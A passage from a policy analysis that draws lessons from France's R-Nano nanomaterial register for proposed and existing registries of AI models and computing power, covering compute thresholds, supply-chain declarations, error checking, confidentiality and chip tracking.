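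But the REACH threshold leaves out many smaller operators. If six French companies each import 300 kg of the same nanomaterial and no other form of the substance, they import 1.8 tonnes in total. None has to register it under REACH, but all six must declare it to R-Nano. Camboni and colleagues estimated that 50% to 60% of the substances in R-Nano's first year were below the REACH threshold. ANSES considers the two systems complementary, partly because REACH concentrates on large tonnages and does not cover research and development. The case for R-Nano depends heavily on how much small quantities matter. They add little to the national tonnage, but they can be hazardous to the people who handle them.

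### The Commission's decision

The European Parliament had asked for an EU reporting scheme before R-Nano existed. The Commission concluded in 2012 that a compulsory scheme was unnecessary, but later assessed several options. One was an EU register in which companies would make a yearly entry for each use or product, including finished articles. This would have let authorities trace nanomaterials along supply chains. The Commission rejected it because of the extra burden on companies, especially small ones.

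In 2017 the Commission instead set up the European Union Observatory for Nanomaterials, a public website run by the European Chemicals Agency. It gathers information from the EU's cosmetics inventory, the French and Belgian registers, and REACH, and imposes no new reporting duty. It listed 328 substances but no quantities when Pavlicek and colleagues examined it.

An observatory of this kind can make existing information easier to find, but it cannot identify materials that nobody has had to report. For nanomaterials below the REACH threshold, it relies partly on the national registers that the Commission chose not to copy, so it would lose some of its content if France and Belgium closed theirs.

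Pavlicek and colleagues still favour an EU register. They argue that differences between national rules make the data hard to compare and may create barriers to trade. A common register could also spare a company that sells in both France and Belgium from describing the same powder twice under different rules. This is a good argument for replacing several registers with one, but it is weaker for the many EU countries that have none, where a common register would be a new cost. A common register would not guarantee better data either, because gaps in suppliers' descriptions could spread through it as they do through R-Nano.

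The Commission's consultants had little evidence of benefits to weigh against the costs, because they studied R-Nano after only one year. In 2014 they reported that the French authorities planned to use the data for a health study of workers exposed to nanomaterials. EpiNano was meant to be such a study, but it closed without being able to show whether exposure had harmed the workers.

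## Which lessons carry over to registries of AI models and computing power?

Governments have created only a few AI registries, and these require much less information than R-Nano does. The more ambitious designs are still proposals. Some would create model registries, government databases in which developers must enter AI models that meet a set criterion. Others would create compute registries, which record who owns or rents large amounts of AI computing hardware, or who carries out large training runs. Many of the proposals rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

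Nobody appears to have compared R-Nano with AI registries at length, so the lessons below are inferences from the French record and the AI proposals. Dionne's paper for Microsoft, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, applies lessons from nanotechnology regulation to AI, but its abstract doesn't mention R-Nano. A 2023 article by Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley in *Nature Nanotechnology* also draws on nanotechnology, but it is about managing new technologies in general.

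### Proposed and existing registries

*It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly, 2023) was an early proposal for an AI registry. Developers of models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would confidentially tell the government about each model's size, training and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

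President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. It also required owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report the clusters' locations and computing capacity. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

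*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed design. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public and review the entry twice a year. The form would cover the developer, the model's size and architecture, training compute, training data, hardware, security, test results and monitoring after release. Businesses using a model powerful enough to need registration would have to check that it was registered. The proposal cites REACH as a precedent, along with American registers of drugs, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens.

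The EU's AI Act comes closest to a registry of powerful models among the rules now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. China's filing system covers services that generate content or could influence public opinion. Providers must file basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of launch, according to McKernon and colleagues.

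The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law also creates a register of companies. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statute, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but no details of its models.

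| Scheme | Trigger | Who files | When | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, proposed 2023 | Size and capabilities around GPT-4's or above | Developer | Before deployment or use | Government |
| US order, 2023 to 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a very large cluster | Developer or cluster owner | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | Government |
| McKernon and colleagues, proposed 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or other measures of size or risk | Developer | Before public release, then reviewed twice a year | Government; the public can check whether a model is registered |
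| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer | Within two weeks | Commission, which must publish a list of models |
| China | Generating content or influencing opinion | Provider | Within ten days of launch | Regulator; some details are public |
| New York, from 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | Developer | Before development, then every two years or after a material change | Public list of companies, without contact details |

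Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A regulator that has to test or approve models will need a list of them, although none of these bills is mainly about creating a registry.

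Proposals for computing power focus on chips. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues suggested in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chip makers, sellers and resellers should report every transfer to a registry. A bill in the U.S. Senate would instead require a licence to export certain chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country.

### What triggers the duty

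A compute threshold is easier to apply than the French definition of a nanomaterial, which depends on counting particles, but it goes out of date faster. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. McKernon and colleagues therefore expect governments to keep revising the criteria.

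The French experience suggests that revisions to a register's scope are hard to plan, because ANSES could not tell from R-Nano which substances a new definition would add. A registry that covers only models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP would likewise hold no information on models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This lesson carries over well because it applies to any register with a threshold. A government could prepare by asking for only the name and training compute of models somewhat below its threshold, much as French research bodies file a shorter declaration.

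France lets ministers set a lower threshold for riskier materials, whereas McKernon and colleagues would write a lower threshold into the rules from the start. Their threshold would drop to 10²³ FLOP for models that are trained mainly on data from certain high-risk fields, such as biology or cyberattacks, or that have been shown to make dangerous work in those fields easier.

A registry must also define what counts as one model. R-Nano treats each variant as a new substance, which would be unworkable for AI because developers change their models so often. GPT-3 began as eight models and grew to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family of models, described by its most capable members. The developer would file a full new entry only when a version exceeded those members by around 20% in size, compute, data or certain dangerous capabilities. Because developers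 might then put all their models into one family to avoid paperwork, the proposal would hold every member to the requirements for the most capable one.

### Who declares

The French duty to declare extends down the supply chain to distributors, but the AI schemes mostly stop at the developer. Under the two model registry proposals, a business customer would only have to check that a model was registered, which takes far less work than filing a declaration. McKernon and colleagues expect this requirement to work best between businesses, since prosecuting individual chatbot users would be a poor use of public money.

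The drawback is that the government would not learn who uses a model or for what. Suppose a registered model gives dangerous advice on drug doses. If hospitals use it through the developer's servers, the developer can supply a list of customers, but no such list exists if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can then download and run). A French-style chain of declarations could identify businesses that resell or adapt the model, but it would be as likely as R-Nano to miss those that didn't file.

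Obligations on customers can also distort what they buy. Some French companies' trading partners reportedly asked for "no nano" products. Businesses that had to check AI models' registrations might similarly prefer models just below the registration threshold, whether or not these were safer. But the French evidence is weak, and checking a registration is a much smaller burden than filing a declaration, so the effect on AI purchases could be slight.

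The French chain is a closer match for chips, which are physical goods that pass through resellers. Chips are also easier to trace than powders such as pigments, which get divided up and mixed into paint. A registry could give each chip a serial number and record its current owner. A chip sold three times would then still count as one chip, avoiding R-Nano's double counting.

### Reusing another company's data

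An AI registry that covered adapted models would probably need something like the French declaration number, because a company that adapts someone else's model rarely knows how much compute the original took to train.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but mistypes the exponent and registers 1.2 × 10²⁵. Two hundred other companies adapt the model and cite its entry. Of these, 195 use 10²³ FLOP each for their own training and five use 10²⁵. All 200 report their own share correctly. The registry applies stricter rules above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also treats an adapted version as a new model, with its own set of duties, if the adaptation used more than a third of the original's compute. (The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a similar one-third test.)

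| | With the wrong figure | With the right figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the base model | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 of 201 | 201 of 201 |
| One-third test | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Adapted versions treated as new models | 5 | 0 |

One typing error keeps all 201 models out of the stricter rules and gives five companies duties they should not have. The 200 adapters, like French distributors, would be unlikely to notice the error.

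The registry itself could catch the mistake. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. If the developer also registered 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, the result would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, ten times the figure on file. The registry could also check the figure against the hardware used. Running 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of that speed for 70 days also comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. These formulas are too rough to detect a 10% error, but they would reveal a tenfold one.

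Correcting the base model's figure fixes all 200 entries if they link to it, but leaves 200 errors if the registry copied the figure into each one. With links, the correction also moves 200 companies into the stricter category at once, so the registry would need to warn them and keep a record of the old figure.

R-Nano is good evidence that a register can come to depend heavily on shared entries. Whether this matters for AI depends on how many adapted models must register. If only the original developers file, an error cannot pass from one filing to the next.

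### Checking the entries

R-Nano's problem with poor measurements applies to some parts of an AI registry more than others. A developer already has the records it needs to calculate training compute, so missing figures should be rare and a regulator can reasonably ask for accuracy. McKernon and colleagues would require the reported figure to be within 10% of an independent assessment.

Test results are more like the French surface measurements. They depend on the method, take skill to produce and are hard for an outsider to judge from a form. A developer could run a weak test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, then truthfully report that the model failed. Making test results a compulsory field would not solve this. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models themselves, while the other two bills before Congress rely on independent organisations. Either approach would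 go well beyond what French inspectors normally do.

Officials also have to find companies that don't file. Hadfield and colleagues argue that registration would help to reveal developers who are trying to avoid scrutiny, but R-Nano shows that a register alone cannot do this, because officials need a separate list of the companies that ought to file. A compute registry could give AI regulators such a list. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, so the registry would show which organisations were capable of it. If a company ran 50,000 chips for 70 days and registered no model, officials would know to ask it why, although the chips might have been running existing models rather than training a new one. This is a strong reason to build the two kinds of registry together.

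Penalties need to suit the size of the company. New York can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. That comes to $365,000 over a year, or 0.07% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The statute allows other penalties too, but this one seems unlikely to worry a large developer. McKernon and colleagues prefer fines based on turnover, and expect the loss of customers to be the stronger incentive.

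### The purpose of the registry

Both model registry proposals would begin by gathering information and leave safety requirements for later. McKernon and colleagues argue that AI safety standards are too immature to make compulsory, and that a simple registry would meet less resistance. France took a similar approach, and the administration has never used its power to demand fuller information on hazards. A government that wants its registry to lead to action could specify in advance what would prompt it to request more information, such as a model reaching a certain score on a test of hacking ability.

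This lesson is weaker than the one about checking, because it rests on a single country and it isn't clear why France never used the power. American officials have also been more willing to intervene, even without a registry. The office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes a federal order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions since April 2026 amount to a licensing system in practice, although the administration disclaimed mandatory licensing in its order.

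New York can ask for more under its existing statute, which says that the disclosure must contain all the information the responsible office requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator has broad authority to make rules, so it could perhaps turn a list of companies into something closer to a model registry without a new law. But EpiNano's difficulties suggest that officials should know how they will use each extra field before adding it, since more precise particle measurements would not have helped that programme.

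### Confidentiality

The case for secrecy is stronger for AI than for most nanomaterials. McKernon and colleagues want to protect trade secrets, and they also worry that the location of data centres could help saboteurs and that test results could show criminals what a model can do. They would give access only to approved people within government, but would let the public check whether a model was registered.

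R-Nano's access rules hindered even people working for the state, such as labour inspectors and EpiNano's recruiters. An AI registry could easily have the same problem. If the commerce ministry holds the entries, a health regulator investigating a medical chatbot or a university team hired by the government to study it may have no right to see them. The law could name these users at the outset and specify which fields each may see. The French evidence supports this lesson fairly well, since the problem arose from how agencies share information and had little to do with nanomaterials.

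### How well the analogy holds

The biggest difference is the number of registrants. R-Nano had 1,092 French declarants in 2025, while only a small number of companies train frontier models. An agency could assign an official to each of these companies and question every entry, which ANSES could not do with more than 9,000 declarations. The blank fields and careless answers in the French register are therefore a poor guide to how a registry limited to frontier developers would work.

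AI also changes faster than nanomaterials. A company that imports a nanomaterial in January normally has until the end of April the following year to declare it, nearly 16 months later, and the material will have changed little by then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about twentyfold in 16 months. Yearly declarations after the fact would therefore be of little use for deciding whether a new model is safe to release. The SAFE AI Act raises the same concern because most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

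The analogy is stronger for registries that reach further down the supply chain. Thousands of companies might adapt models or build products on them, and many would know as little about the original model as a French wholesaler knows about a pigment. Chips can also change hands after the manufacturer has counted them. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China through the company Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, and had earlier told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Even a perfect count of shipments would not show where the chips went next, so a compute registry would need reports from resellers and some way to check them.
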